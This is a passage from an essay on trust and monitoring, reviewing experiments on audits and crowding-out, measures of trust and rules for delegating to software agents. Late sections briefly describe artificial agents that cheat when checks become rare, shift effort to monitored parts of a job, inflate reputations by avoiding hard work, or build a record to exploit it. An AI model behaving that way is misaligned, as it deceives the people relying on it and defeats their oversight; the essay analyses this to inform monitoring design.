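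The lower check rate did not necessarily benefit the people who chose it. Goeschl and Jarke report that when checks cost money, the joint payoff held up, but trustees received a larger share of it. The trustors bore the whole cost of checking, while the trustees benefited from being trusted.

### Fewer audits at a call centre

Economists call a trustee a "rational cheater" if he shirks when he stands to gain more than he expects to lose. The vetting firm in the inspection game is one. In *Monitoring, Motivation, and Management*, Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues (2002) looked for rational cheaters among the employees of a call centre company. The callers solicited donations and earned more when they reported more pledges, so they could profit by inventing pledges. The company audited some of the results, and the experiment varied the audit rate.

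Many callers cheated more when audits became rarer, as the theory predicts, and this was the dominant pattern according to Goeschl and Jarke's summary. But a substantial share did not become less honest, and the difference between callers was related to how they felt the company treated them in general.

The second group matters to a trustor because these are the people James's h is meant to count, those who work honestly when nobody checks. A trustor who has only watched people under supervision can't pick them out. Nagin and colleagues could roughly identify them by changing the level of supervision and seeing whose behavior changed. But a caller who doesn't respond to a lower audit rate may be loyal or may not have noticed the change. A loyal caller will probably stay honest next year, while one who hadn't noticed may start cheating after hearing from a colleague that audits have become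 rare.

Having mostly loyal employees also reduces the need for checks less than one might expect. Suppose, in the earlier inspection game, that 10 percent of vetting firms take every bribe that pays and the rest take none. The buyer can't tell them apart, and without checks it loses an average of 1 per job. To deter the dishonest 10 percent, it still has to check slightly more than 20 percent of all jobs, because that rate doesn't depend on how many firms are tempted. The checks cost 0.21 per job, so they are worth keeping until the dishonest share falls to about 2 percent. Below that, the buyer saves money by trusting every firm and accepting the occasional loss.

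Laboratory evidence is consistent with the call centre evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, Schweitzer and Ho (2005) paired 210 people anonymously for fifteen rounds of a trust game and found that frequent monitoring increased what they call trust behaviour. Participants also behaved strategically when they could anticipate the monitoring, as one would expect if some of them behaved well because they were being watched. The term "trust behaviour" is therefore awkward, since the monitoring may have worked by deterrence.

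#### Cheating where nobody looks

Most jobs have several parts, and a trustor usually checks only some of them. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, Belot and Schröder hired students to identify euro coins. The students could work carelessly, hand in their work late or steal coins. The researchers monitored the quality of the work and, in some cases, penalised mistakes. They recorded punctuality and theft but did not monitor them.

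Monitoring the quality of the students' work improved it only when the penalties were harsh, and made the students substantially less punctual whatever the penalties. About 10 percent of the students stole coins, and monitoring made no difference to that.

Mild monitoring did harm, since it made students somewhat less punctual without improving the quality of their work. An employer who looked only at quality would miss this and conclude that strict monitoring worked and mild monitoring did nothing. The reason for the lateness is less clear. Students who faced harsh penalties may have finished late because they spent longer on each coin, but that doesn't explain why students were also late under mild monitoring, which did not improve their work. Annoyance at the monitoring fits that result better, though the experiment did not directly test their feelings.

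The buying agent has the same difficulty with its vetting firm. If it checks whether certificates are genuine, but not whether the firm has kept the client's supplier list confidential, a good record on certificates is little evidence that the firm has protected the list. Checking more certificates would not help, and might give the buyer misplaced confidence in the rest of the firm's work.

#### Teams that trust each other too much

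The callers and the coin sorters worked for somebody who could audit them, but members of a self-managing team have to monitor each other. Langfred (2004), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students and found that members who trusted each other highly were reluctant to do this. Low monitoring alone did not make a team perform badly, but performance suffered when it was combined with high individual autonomy, meaning that members had a lot of freedom to decide how to do their own part of the work.

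Work in such a team can go wrong even if nobody cheats. Suppose two colleagues divide 100 suppliers between them. One rejects any supplier with an expired certificate, while the other accepts it if a renewal is pending. Both work hard and honestly, but the finished list is inconsistent, and neither notices because neither looks at the other's half. If they had agreed on a procedure beforehand, or had to pass each file back and forth, they would have noticed the difference without deliberate checking. When people work with high autonomy, monitoring is one of the few remaining ways to notice such differences.

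Langfred did not assign trust or autonomy to teams at random, so something else about the high-trust, high-autonomy teams may have lowered their performance. The result is still a useful correction to the models in the previous sections, where a check can reveal only whether the partner cooperated. By checking on a colleague, a person also learns what the colleague is doing, which she may need to know even if she fully trusts the colleague.

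### When a check gives offence

The economist Bruno Frey argued in 1993 that closer monitoring can make people work less. This can happen when an employer and employee have a "psychological contract", an unwritten understanding about what they owe each other. The employee takes closer monitoring as a sign of distrust and responds by doing less, which Frey calls the crowding-out effect. Standard theory predicts only a disciplining effect, in which more monitoring produces more effort, so expense is the only reason to limit it. Frey expects the crowding-out effect to be stronger than the disciplining effect in personal relationships and weaker in abstract ones, such as those between strangers in a competitive market.

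In James's example, an unmonitored firm worked honestly only if it valued its promise at 25 or more, while a monitored firm, which risked its fee, needed to value it at only 5. Suppose Frey's effect also applies, so that monitoring offends the firm and lowers the value it puts on its promise by x. A monitored firm must then start with a value of at least 5 + x to work honestly. Monitoring still makes more firms honest if x is below 20, but makes fewer honest if x is above 20.

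So a check backfires when the goodwill it destroys outweighs the deterrence it adds. If the check exposed only one shirking firm in ten, instead of half of them, the expected penalty would fall from 20 to 4, and even a small insult would outweigh it. A trustor should worry most about visible checks that rarely detect shirking or have no consequences. The students' lateness after mild monitoring is at least consistent with this.

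#### Falk and Kosfeld's experiment

*The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006) reports the best-known laboratory test of Frey's argument. An agent starts with 120 points and decides how many to transfer to a principal, who receives double the amount transferred. Before the agent decides, the principal chooses whether to require a minimum transfer. A selfish agent would transfer only the minimum if there is one and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects selfishness should always set a minimum.

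Falk and Kosfeld ran the game with minimums of 5, 10 and 20 points.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average transfer if left free | Average transfer if the principal imposed the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Imposing the minimum of 5 reduced the agent's transfer by about 13 points on average, which was worth 26 points to the principal. The loss shrank as the minimum rose, because a higher minimum forced selfish agents to give more, offsetting more of what offended agents held back. Most principals seem to have understood this, since they chose not to impose a minimum of 5 or 10.

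Falk and Kosfeld also tried setting a minimum of 10 themselves instead of leaving the choice to the principal. Agents then transferred more than when the principal imposed the same minimum. Since the only difference was who chose the minimum, this supports the idea that agents were reacting to a sign of distrust.

The experiment is less direct evidence about monitoring because the principal never checks anything. A minimum transfer prevents the worst behaviour but gives the principal no information, and agents risk neither discovery nor a penalty. In the calculation above, this leaves the insult and the guaranteed minimum but removes the deterrent. An employer would need a different experiment to learn how random audits affect morale.

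#### The replications

The effect was also smaller elsewhere. In *Hidden Costs of Control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner repeated the treatments with minimums of 5 and 10 three times, with 364 people from ordinary student subject pools with varied demographics. (The 2012 published version adds a fourth repetition.) They describe their results as largely in conflict with the original study. Agents held back when the principal controlled them, but mostly by small amounts, and the outcome was what the paper calls low-trust relationships between principals and agents.

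Whether a principal should impose control depends on how much it reduces generous agents' transfers, because it also makes selfish agents give more. Suppose four of ten agents would give nothing if left free and the other six would give 30 points each, an average of 18. If the principal imposes a minimum of 10, the four selfish agents give 10 each. If the other six are offended enough to cut their transfers to 20, the average falls to 16 and the principal would have done better without the minimum. If they cut them only to 28, the average rises to nearly 21 and the principal gains from control. In this example, control leaves the principal worse off if the generous agents cut their transfers by more than about 7 points each.

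The replications therefore suggest that control does reduce some people's effort, but that this loss is often too small to outweigh the gain from restraining selfish people. The size of the loss appears to depend on who takes part.

Ziegelmeyer and colleagues also gave their participants Falk and Kosfeld's questionnaire, which describes hypothetical workplaces and asks how motivated the reader would feel in each. Participants said that control would demotivate them, much as those in the original study had, but they barely reacted to it when points were at stake. People may overestimate how much they would mind being controlled. Or an anonymous transfer of points may be too unlike a job for anyone to take offence, and the questionnaire may come closer to real working life. The second explanation would be consistent with Frey's view, since he never claimed that strangers would care much.

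#### Discipline and crowding out together

Dickinson and Villeval (2008), in *Does monitoring decrease work effort?*, tested both of Frey's effects in the same experiment. The principal first chose how intensively to monitor, at a cost, and the agent then chose how hard to work, knowing the principal's choice. Some principals and agents stayed together, while others met a new partner each round. The principal's pay either rose with the agent's output or was fixed. When it was fixed, the agent couldn't reward a kind principal by working harder or punish a suspicious one by slacking, so comparing the two conditions helps to show whether agents are reacting to the principal as a person.

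As Goeschl and Jarke summarise the results, agents worked harder when principals monitored more, but crowding out weakened this effect, without reversing it, when the same two people stayed together. This is a mild form of the pattern Frey predicted. However, pairs who stay together in a laboratory are still anonymous and have known each other for perhaps an hour. Colleagues who have worked together for ten years might react more strongly.

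### How to check without insulting anyone

If a check insults people because it reveals the trustor's opinion of them, then checks that reveal less about that opinion should do less harm. Falk and Kosfeld's agents minded a minimum less when the principal had not chosen it. Similarly, an employee should mind an audit less when the law requires it, when everybody is audited, or when a lottery picked her file. This is an inference from one treatment in one experiment, but it supports the same methods as the inspection game, for different reasons. A buyer that uses a public lottery to choose which jobs to check makes its check rate credible and shows that it did not pick a firm out of distrust.

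A trustor can also keep individual checks out of sight, as in Goeschl and Jarke's experiment. They chose hidden checks partly because many real ones are hidden. A shop's cameras are in plain view, for example, but nobody watches the footage all the time. Hiding the checks also let Goeschl and Jarke rule out two effects of visible checking. A trustee who sees a check may resent it and feel justified in cheating, and a trustor may make a show of not checking to encourage honesty.

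A manager who tells a new employee "I won't be looking over your shoulder" can hope for something in return only if the employee can tell that she means it, which is hard when checks are hidden. A trustor who hides the whole practice of checking, and not just the individual checks, also loses the deterrent. It seems best to announce the policy of checking but hide the individual checks, provided that trustees don't resent the policy itself.

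Crowding out can also make checks hard to withdraw. Suppose an employer audits a loyal employee, who resents it and becomes a rational cheater. She still behaves well as long as the audits are frequent enough, so the employer sees an excellent record and cuts the audits. She then begins to cheat. None of these experiments followed people long enough to see whether this happens. If it does, a trustor who checks heavily at the start of a relationship to establish trust, as the trust-based cooperator does, might reduce the honesty it was trying to find.

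### Which findings could hold for artificial trustees

The response to audits at the call centre requires only that the trustee can gain by cheating, has some idea of how likely a check is, and acts on that estimate, so it doesn't depend on human emotions. A program that chooses its actions by their expected payoff meets these conditions, as would a program whose owner takes bribes and adjusts it to the client's checking habits. A program whose behaviour doesn't vary with the check rate is more like the faulty sensor to which Burgess's sampling rule applies.

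Langfred's result could also apply to programs, since two programs that work separately on parts of one task can produce incompatible results even if neither has any attitude toward the other. Programs could likewise move effort from unmonitored parts of a job to monitored ones, if they gain only from the measured parts. The late students are a weaker guide here, because annoyance may explain their lateness better than a shift of effort does.

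Frey's crowding-out effect, Falk and Kosfeld's results, and the weakening of discipline that Dickinson and Villeval found in lasting pairs all depend on a trustee that interprets a check as distrust and does worse work because of it. An ordinary vetting program has no such reaction, so the buyer can check it as often as the budget allows. Language models learn from human writing and can produce the words of an offended employee, but experiments on students can't show whether a model's work also gets worse when somebody checks it. That would require testing the models themselves.

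An artificial trustee may lack the loyalty of the callers who stayed honest when audits became rarer. The call centre company had a mixed workforce, so a lower audit rate led only some people to cheat. A client that uses a thousand copies of the same program has no such mixture to limit the damage if it checks too little. If one copy cheats whenever the check rate falls below 20 percent, the others will probably do the same, so lowering the rate to 19 percent could take the client from almost no defections to a thousand at once.

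## Is an agent that stops checking really trusting?

Theorists disagree about whether a client that halves its checks on its vetting firm has come to trust the firm more. Some philosophers define trust partly as doing without supervision. Others point out that a client may skip checks for reasons unrelated to the firm, or may keep checking a firm it trusts.

The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 2013 that trust involves "economizing on monitoring, supervision, and audits". Loi, Ferrario and Viganò (2023) quote her remark in *How much do you trust me?* and build a measure of trust on the same idea. Economizing on monitoring means doing less of it, so Baier's trustor may still check a little. In her earlier work, Baier put more weight on the trustor's acceptance of vulnerability, and a lack of supervision is only one source of vulnerability.

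Some precautions seem to leave trust intact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* describes someone who relies on another person to drive straight home after work, then secretly follows the car. The follower seems to have stopped trusting the driver. But a parent who buys extra insurance before lending a car to a teenager may still trust the teenager. The insurance limits the damage if something goes wrong, while following the car guards against the betrayal itself. By the same reasoning, a buying agent that insures its shipments can still trust its vetting firm, but one that rechecks the firm's reports trusts it less.

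### Reasons not to check

Keren argues in *Trust and Belief* that whether someone trusts depends on why they take no precautions. Suppose a shop owner leaves an employee alone with a full till. If she turns on the security camera to watch him, she doesn't trust him, even if she believes he is honest and only wants to be safe. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets the camera, she doesn't trust him either. To trust him, she must see his trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions.

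Keren calls this a "preemptive" reason, meaning a reason not to act on certain other reasons. He takes the idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A soldier who accepts an order, for example, sets his own opinion aside instead of weighing it against the order. Similarly, a parent who hears a child crying may go on watching a show because she trusts the babysitter. Keren thinks this explains why trust resists contrary evidence and why it often doesn't survive close examination. Looking for evidence is itself a precaution, so a person who trusts has a reason not to do it.

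He supports the argument with a case about medical diagnosis. If two people each examine a patient and then compare their conclusions, each relies on the other, and their agreement is useful evidence. If each takes the other's word, and they find this out, neither has any basis for the diagnosis. Two vetting programs that each approved a supplier because the other had would be in the same position.

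The reason not to check must also come from a belief about the trustee. Keren imagines a captain who orders a sergeant to act as if he trusts a private. The sergeant has a reason to take no precautions, but it comes from the captain's authority, so he may not trust the private. A buying agent that stops checking only because each check costs 16 also seems to fail this requirement, since a check would cost the same whatever the agent thought of the firm. An agent that cannot check can still meet the requirement if it would be willing to skip checks it could make.

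Parents who leave an unreliable teenager in charge of the house, hoping she will live up to the responsibility, are a harder case. They seem to trust her without believing she is trustworthy. Keren replies that they may believe it to some degree, and that if they have serious doubts, they may only be acting as if they trust her. This is plausible, but it means an observer can't tell from the parents' behaviour alone whether they trust her.

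### A measure based on planned monitoring

Loi and colleagues don't require the trustor to have any particular reason for skipping checks. In their account, an agent can trust highly because circumstances favour little monitoring, even if it doesn't think the trustee especially trustworthy. Their measure of trust combines the trustor's expected success, what it would gain or lose, and the resources it plans to use for monitoring.

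Let M be the money that the trustor plans to spend on monitoring, and s(M) the chance of success it expects at that level of spending. (They write these as m and p(m).) G is the gain from success and L the loss from failure. The expected value of relying on the trustee, before subtracting the cost of monitoring, is

E(M) = s(M) × G − (1 − s(M)) × L

They call E the "stakes", although in ordinary usage stakes are what one could win or lose. Trust exists only when E is positive, and it follows two axioms:

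- If the function s stays the same, more monitoring means less trust.
- If M stays the same, a higher E means more trust.

The function s describes how reliable the trustee seems at every possible level of monitoring. If a manager becomes more confident only because she has added weekly meetings, s hasn't changed and her trust has fallen. If she becomes more confident without adding monitoring, s has risen and so has her trust.

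To turn the axioms into a number, Loi and colleagues set trust t at 1 when the trustor plans no monitoring, and assume that it falls as monitoring rises:

dt/dM = −t^q / E(M)

An extra dollar of monitoring therefore reduces trust more when relying on the trustee has a low expected value. The parameter q, which is greater than 1, controls how fast trust falls. Let I(M) be the integral of 1/E from 0 to M. The solution is

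t(M) = [1 + (q − 1) × I(M)]^(−1/(q − 1))

When q is 2, this simplifies to 1 / (1 + I(M)). As q approaches 1, it becomes e^(−I(M)).

Loi and colleagues give the example of Claire, a chief executive who would gain $150,000 if her employees' project succeeded and lose $100,000 if it failed. Without monitoring, she puts the chance of success at 60 percent, so relying on the team has an expected value of $50,000. She plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which raises the chance to 86 percent and the expected value to $115,000. They assume that her confidence rises linearly with the amount she spends, M, so that the expected value E(M) is 50,000 + M until success is certain. The integral is then ln(115,000 / 50,000), or about 0.83, and with q at 2 her trust is 1 / 1.83, or 0.55. If she were certain of success without monitoring but still spent the $65,000, her trust would be about 0.70.

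The example also shows that this measure of trust can depend only weakly on Claire's opinion of her team. Each dollar she spends on monitoring raises her expected value by a dollar, so she expects to end up $50,000 better off whether she spends nothing or $65,000. If she cared only about money, she would be indifferent between all levels of spending up to $100,000, where success becomes certain. Her measured trust could therefore be anywhere from 0.48 to 1 without any change in her opinion of the team or her expected profit.

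The measure has a more serious problem when monitoring is zero, because t is then 1 whatever the trustor expects. If Claire had no way to monitor the project and put its chance of success at 41 percent, the expected value would be only $2,500, but her trust would be complete. At 39 percent, the expected value would be negative and she would have no trust at all. A second manager who put the chance at 95 percent and also planned no monitoring would score 1, the same as Claire at 41 percent. This conflicts with the second axiom, under which the more confident manager should trust more.

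Loi and colleagues discuss a trustor who relies on a doubtful partner for lack of alternatives and can hardly monitor that partner. They expect their account to class this as low trust. Their formula can give that result if the trustor plans at least some monitoring and expects little from the partner, but not if the trustor plans no monitoring (M = 0).

Estimating q raises another difficulty. Loi and colleagues propose asking Claire how much she trusts her team at two low levels of monitoring and calculating q from her answers, so the measure relies partly on self-reported trust. The value of q also affects the result. Claire's 0.55 would be 0.61 if q were 3 and 0.43 if it were close to 1.

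Their rules about what counts as monitoring are more useful for designing experiments. They count only spending that the trustor plans before the work starts, so looking up a firm's reputation before hiring it doesn't count. They also advise against comparing trust across different contexts, where context includes the gains and losses, the price of monitoring and how workers react to it. If cameras become cheaper, the same $1,000 buys more surveillance, so comparing dollar amounts from before and after the price fell would reveal little about trust.

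### Levels of trust among artificial agents

Taddeo's simpler formula for artificial agents, y = (1 − 2x)³, gives the level of trust, y, based only on x, the share of its resources that the trustor uses. Because a system can record the time and energy its agents use, its manager could calculate a level of trust for each working relationship. The level is negative, meaning distrust, when one agent supervises another so closely that it almost replaces it.

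The power in the formula represents how friendly the environment is. Agents in a friendly system face fewer dangers and normally supervise one another less, so Taddeo treats any supervision there as a stronger sign of low trust. An agent that uses 20 percent of its resources on supervision has a trust level of about 0.22 with a power of 3, but only 0.08 with a power of 5. Above 50 percent, however, a higher power raises the level. At 80 percent it goes from −0.22 to −0.08, so the formula gives less distrust in the friendlier system, which is hard to reconcile with her explanation.

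Loi and colleagues object that Taddeo considers how likely the trustee is to succeed but not how much success is worth to the trustor. Her method needs no survey, since a manager could apply it to records of what agents did. But those records can't show why an agent used few resources.

### Calculated risk and willingness to be vulnerable

The economist Williamson (1993) argues in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* that an agent that works out whether a check is worth making isn't trusting. He calls "calculative trust" a contradiction in terms. If a buyer accepts a risk because the odds are good enough, Williamson sees nothing to gain from also calling this trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone quote him as reserving the word for special relationships between family, friends and lovers. He also thinks that using it in commerce does harm, because the friendly language misleads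 innocent people and gives cynics an advantage.

Williamson's argument is strong for programs that follow a threshold. If a buying agent accepts unchecked work whenever it estimates that the firm is at least 74 percent likely to be honest, calling this trust doesn't change any of the agent's decisions.

Castelfranchi and Falcone accept that the word "trust" would be redundant if trust were only a probability, but reply that a theory of trust must also explain where the probability comes from. They imagine an anxious father whose daughter is out with a boy from her brother's school. The father would ask his son about the boy's character and morals, not the colour of his car, and he wouldn't ask for the probability that the boy will assault her. This is a good reason to study how people judge one another, but Williamson could accept all of it and still call the father's final decision a calculated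 risk.

The management researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman define trust by the trustor's willingness rather than its calculations. In their 1995 definition, which Loi and colleagues quote, a trustor is willing to be vulnerable to another party because it expects that party to do something important to the trustor, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". On this definition, a client can trust a firm and still audit it because the law requires audits. A client that can't audit a firm and has no other firm to hire is vulnerable whether or not it is willing to be, so its vulnerability alone doesn't show that it trusts the firm.

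Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust and control*, try to accommodate both sides by distinguishing two kinds of trust. Strict trust is confidence in the trustee's own willingness and competence. Global trust is everything the trustor needs in order to rely on the trustee, and may include confidence in controls, the people or systems that operate them, and the authorities behind them. In one sense, control excludes strict trust, because a trustor with enough strict trust wouldn't need controls. But controls can complete global trust when strict trust isn't enough.

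In James's model of a buyer and a vetting firm, the buyer might think the firm is 50 percent likely to work fully if unmonitored and 95 percent likely if monitored. This buyer has little strict trust in the firm but, with monitoring, has enough global trust to hire it. A rival buyer might think better of the firm but refuse to hire it because the rival doubts its own auditors.

Castelfranchi and Falcone add that control can increase even strict trust by making the trustee more willing or more effective. For example, if a client corrects a vetting firm's mistakes every week, the firm may learn to recognise forged certificates, and the client may then trust it more when the corrections stop. This is compatible with the first axiom of Loi and colleagues, which compares levels of monitoring while the trustee's perceived reliability stays the same. They treat a long relationship as a chain of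 separate tasks, so close monitoring during one task can make the trustor more trusting in the next.

Castelfranchi and Falcone also distinguish control that discourages violations and mistakes from control that limits the harm after one has occurred. A surprise audit is mainly the first kind, while a backup supplier is the second. The insurance example suggests that the second kind is easier to combine with trust, since a trustor can prepare for failure without watching the trustee. Counting both kinds of precaution together could therefore make a prudent trustor look distrustful.

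### Two buyers who check one report in five

Suppose two buyers each receive 100 vetting reports. Twenty reports concern large orders, on which a bad supplier would cost the buyer 1,000. The other 80 concern small orders, on which the loss would be 100. A check always exposes a bad report in time to prevent the loss, and the vetting firms don't know how often the buyers check. The first buyer pays 10 for a check and thinks 2 percent of reports are bad. The second pays 100 and thinks 20 percent are bad.

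| | First buyer | Second buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a check | 10 | 100 |
| Expected share of bad reports | 2% | 20% |
| Expected loss on an unchecked large order | 20 | 200 |
| Expected loss on an unchecked small order | 2 | 20 |
| Reports worth checking | The 20 large orders | The 20 large orders |

Both buyers check one report in five, although the second thinks a bad report is ten times as likely. Someone who saw only this rate would conclude that the buyers trusted their firms equally. If both paid 15 for a check, the first would still check only its 20 large orders, while the second would check all 100.

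Counting money instead of checks helps here, because the first buyer spends 200 and the second 2,000. If each had a budget of 10,000, Taddeo's formula would give levels of about 0.88 and 0.22, which would rank them correctly. But if the second buyer's budget were 100,000, its level would also be about 0.88, even though its opinion of the firm hadn't changed.

Money is a poor guide to trust when a high price stops the checks altogether. Suppose a third buyer would have to pay 100 for a check and thinks 9 percent of reports are bad. It expects to lose 90 on an unchecked large order, which is less than the price of a check, so it checks nothing. As long as relying on the firm has a positive expected value, the formula of Loi and colleagues assigns this buyer a trust of 1. The first buyer gets less than 1, although it is far less suspicious. Loi and colleagues would not compare the two buyers,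 because the buyers face different prices. That avoids the wrong ranking but doesn't settle which buyer trusts more.

A trustor might skip a check because of its price or for other reasons. For each of the common reasons, we would expect a different change to make the trustor start checking.

| Why the trustor skips checks | What should make it check more |
|---|---|
| Checks are expensive | A lower price |
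| Little is at stake | A larger order |
| It has no way to check | Access to the evidence |
| It is careless | A reminder, but not a lower price or a larger order |
| It thinks well of the trustee | A worse record |

A trustor may even skip checks because it distrusts the trustee. Loi and colleagues describe a worker who forgets or ignores every correction, so supervising him wastes money. His employer gives him simple tasks and leaves him alone. If he became more conscientious, supervision would become worthwhile and the employer might watch him more closely. They also mention a trustor that stops monitoring because of a threat, which gives it no reason to think better of the trustee.

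### An experiment to separate the causes

Perret and colleagues propose selling a trustor information about a partner's last move and counting how often the trustor declines it. At a single price, that count can't separate these causes. An experimenter would have to vary the price and the possible loss while holding the partner's record fixed. For example, the experimenter could show a trustor a series of new partners, each with 49 honest reports out of 50, and offer checks at prices from 0 to 200, with possible losses from 100 to 1,000.

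Two precautions would keep the results clear. The trustor shouldn't learn the result of any check until the end, because each result would change its opinion of partners in general. The trustor should also know that each partner acted before the experimenter chose the price of a check. Otherwise it might expect more defection when checks were expensive, because partners could predict that it would buy fewer.

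The highest price a trustor will pay for a check indicates how likely it thinks a bad report is. If it pays 15 but not 25 to avoid a possible loss of 1,000, and cares only about average profit, it must put the chance of a bad report between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. Such a trustor should also make the same choice if the experimenter doubles both the price and the loss. If it buys more checks when both double, it may fear large losses more than its opinion of the partner would justify.

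Some trustors might decline checks even when they are free. They could be careless, or trusting in Keren's sense and see the partner's good record as a reason not to look. The experimenter could tell which by keeping the price and the loss fixed and showing them some partners with worse records. A careless trustor would keep skipping checks, while one that had relied on the good record should start buying them.

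Choosing a free check wouldn't prove distrust, however. In Goeschl and Jarke's experiment, trustors who could check for free did so even in the last round, when they had no decision left to protect. Keren counts an action as a precaution only if the trustor takes it to guard against a risk, and these trustors may just have been curious. A small price would discourage people from checking out of curiosity, but it would also discourage some who were mildly suspicious.

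The same design could test Williamson's claim that trust adds nothing to calculated risk. Half the trustors would deal with people, and the other half with a machine that failed at random. The experimenter would tell both groups the same failure rate and offer the same checks against the same losses. If the two groups bought equally many checks, the probability and the payoffs would be enough to explain their behaviour. If trustors bought fewer checks on a person than on the machine, they would be trusting the person more than the failure rate could explain. They might instead buy more, since Bohnet and Zeckhauser found that players demanded better odds when a person, rather than chance, could let them down.

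## How do software agents decide whom to rely on and how closely to watch?

A program that hands work to other programs needs a rule for choosing them and a rule for checking them, whether or not this counts as trusting them. Taddeo's model has about the simplest rule for choosing, which is to rely on a candidate if its share of successes at similar tasks is above a threshold. The designer can fix the threshold, or the agents can derive it from the average record in the system. Taddeo has the agents set it above that average, and expects the risk to trustors to stay low because only very reliable candidates get work.

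The rule is easy to program, but a ratio doesn't reflect how long the record is. Suppose the threshold is 0.94 and a vetting program gets 85 percent of its reports right. It has about an 18 percent chance of getting at least 19 of its first 20 reports right, which is enough to pass. Over its first 100 reports, its chance of passing is well below 1 percent. Short records are common because a buyer needs a separate one for each kind of task.

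A new agent has no ratio, and it can't get ratings from other clients until somebody hires it. If every buyer has a proven alternative, nobody has much reason to give the new agent its first job.

A high ratio can also be misleading. If earlier clients checked every report, the ratio measures how the vetter works under supervision, which James's model separates from how it works when trusted. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for how AI agents should hand work to one another, points out that an agent can also inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. A vetter that gets 99 percent of easy cases and 85 percent of hard ones right scores 0.92 if half its cases are hard, and fails the threshold. Another vetter that is equally good at easy cases but refuses hard ones scores 0.99.

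### Hiring an agent without a record

Burnett, Norman and Sycara, in *Trust Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (2011), studied systems where agents come and go too quickly to build much of a record. Cautious agents in these systems refuse to deal with strangers, so the strangers never acquire a record, and agents can stop dealing with each other altogether. The paper's solution is to let a trustor with little trust add controls: payments that depend on performance, monitoring, or a threat to the trustee's reputation.

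In the model, a trustee chooses between high and low effort, and the job then succeeds or fails. The trustor may have a general estimate of how often the trustee succeeds, or separate estimates for each level of effort. To see why separate estimates matter, suppose a buyer (the trustor) gains 12 if a job succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. A vetter (the trustee) succeeds 75 percent of the time with high effort and 25 percent with low effort. High effort costs the vetter 2, low effort costs it 1, and it won't take a job that leaves it with a profit below 1.

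| Buyer's strategy | What the buyer pays | Buyer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Delegate at a fixed price | 3 | −0.75, because the vetter makes low effort |
| Pay by result | 3.5 for success, 1.5 for failure | 5.75 |
| Monitor effort and pay for it | 3 for high effort, plus 2 for monitoring | 3.75 |
| Don't delegate | 0 | 0 |

Paying by result is the best strategy here. Paying the vetter 2 more for success than for failure is just enough to make high effort worthwhile. But the buyer can work out that gap only if it knows how much effort improves the odds. If it thought effort raised the chance of success only from 45 to 55 percent, it would need a gap of 10, and would have to pay 7.5 for success and fine the vetter 2.5 for failure. If it thought effort made no difference, no gap would be large enough. The buyer learns the true odds by monitoring, because without monitoring it can see a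 failure but not how hard the vetter tried.

Monitoring is therefore partly an investment in information, and Burnett and colleagues give a rule for when to make it. The trustor calculates how one more good or bad observation would change the value of its next deal with the trustee, and monitors only if that change could exceed the cost of monitoring. For example, suppose a buyer estimates a vetter's success rate as (successes + 1) / (jobs + 2). One success would raise the estimate for a stranger from 0.50 to 0.67, which is worth about 2.2 on the next job, slightly more than the monitoring cost of 2. For a vetter with eight successes in ten jobs, one more would raise the estimate only from 0.75 to 0.77, which is worth 0.25. The buyer therefore monitors only the stranger. Because the rule looks only one deal ahead, it undervalues what a buyer learns at the start of a long relationship.

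The trustee's reputation can replace part of the payment. Burnett and colleagues assume that trustees compete on expected loss, which is the chance of failure multiplied by the minimum profit the trustee demands. If the best competitor's expected loss is 0.2, the vetter with a reputation of 0.75, and so a 0.25 chance of failure, can demand a profit of at most 0.2 / 0.25, or 0.8. That maximum would rise to about 0.87 after one success and fall to about 0.65 after one failure. The difference of about 0.22 already gives the vetter some reason to try, so the buyer can narrow the gap in its own payments. If the vetter has no competitors, its reputation doesn't help the buyer in this way.

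For each job, the trustor goes through the following steps:

1. Find the available candidates, and any other agents that can give an opinion of them.
2. Estimate each candidate's chance of success.
3. Work out the best contract for each candidate under each strategy.
4. Offer the job to the candidate whose best contract promises the most, or keep the job back if none is better than not delegating.
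5. Try another candidate if the first refuses.
6. Observe the result, and the effort if monitoring, then pay and update the estimates.

Burnett and colleagues simulated 40 trustors and 500 trustees over 500 steps, with the payoffs used above. The agents met in 20 groups of ten that each lasted five steps. At every step, each agent also had a 1 percent chance of being permanently replaced by a new one, so fewer than one in a hundred of the original agents would remain at the end. The trustees belonged to five hidden types, from reliable to random.

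Trustors that could only delegate at a fixed price gained about 1.8 per interaction. Those that could pay by result but not monitor gained around zero, because they never learned how effort affected the odds of success. When trustors could also monitor, the gain rose to about 2.4 by the end, and with reputational incentives it reached about 3.6. Monitoring became less common over time but never stopped, because new agents kept arriving.

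These figures count only the trustors' gains. A trustor that uses reputation as an incentive can pay the trustee less, so some of the last increase probably came out of the trustees' earnings. The five types also don't include a trust-based defector, which builds up a good record in order to exploit it. Such an agent could easily exploit a system where trustors monitor strangers and then stop.

### Prescribing the steps or only the goal

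A contract also has to specify the task. Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) describes a scale from closed to open delegation. In closed delegation, the client prescribes every step, such as "look up this certificate in the national register and report whether it is valid". In open delegation, the client gives only the goal, such as "make sure this supplier is safe to buy from". The client can also leave the timing open by telling the vetter to replace a supplier if necessary.

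Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is often unavoidable. The client may not know what the vetter will find in a foreign register, or may lack the expertise to say how to handle it. When several agents each receive an open part of a larger job, they may carry out a plan that no single agent knows in full.

Defection is harder to recognise when the client gives the vetter only a goal, because the client has no prescribed steps to compare with what the vetter did. A good vetter may also depart from its instructions for the client's benefit. Falcone and Castelfranchi distinguish an agent that does exactly what the client asked from one that does more, one that gets the same result by a different method, and one that pursues an interest the client had overlooked. Suppose the client asks for a certificate check and the vetter instead recommends a different supplier. The vetter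 may have discovered that the original supplier is nearly bankrupt, or it may have taken a commission from the new one. The client has to examine the vetter's reasons to know which.

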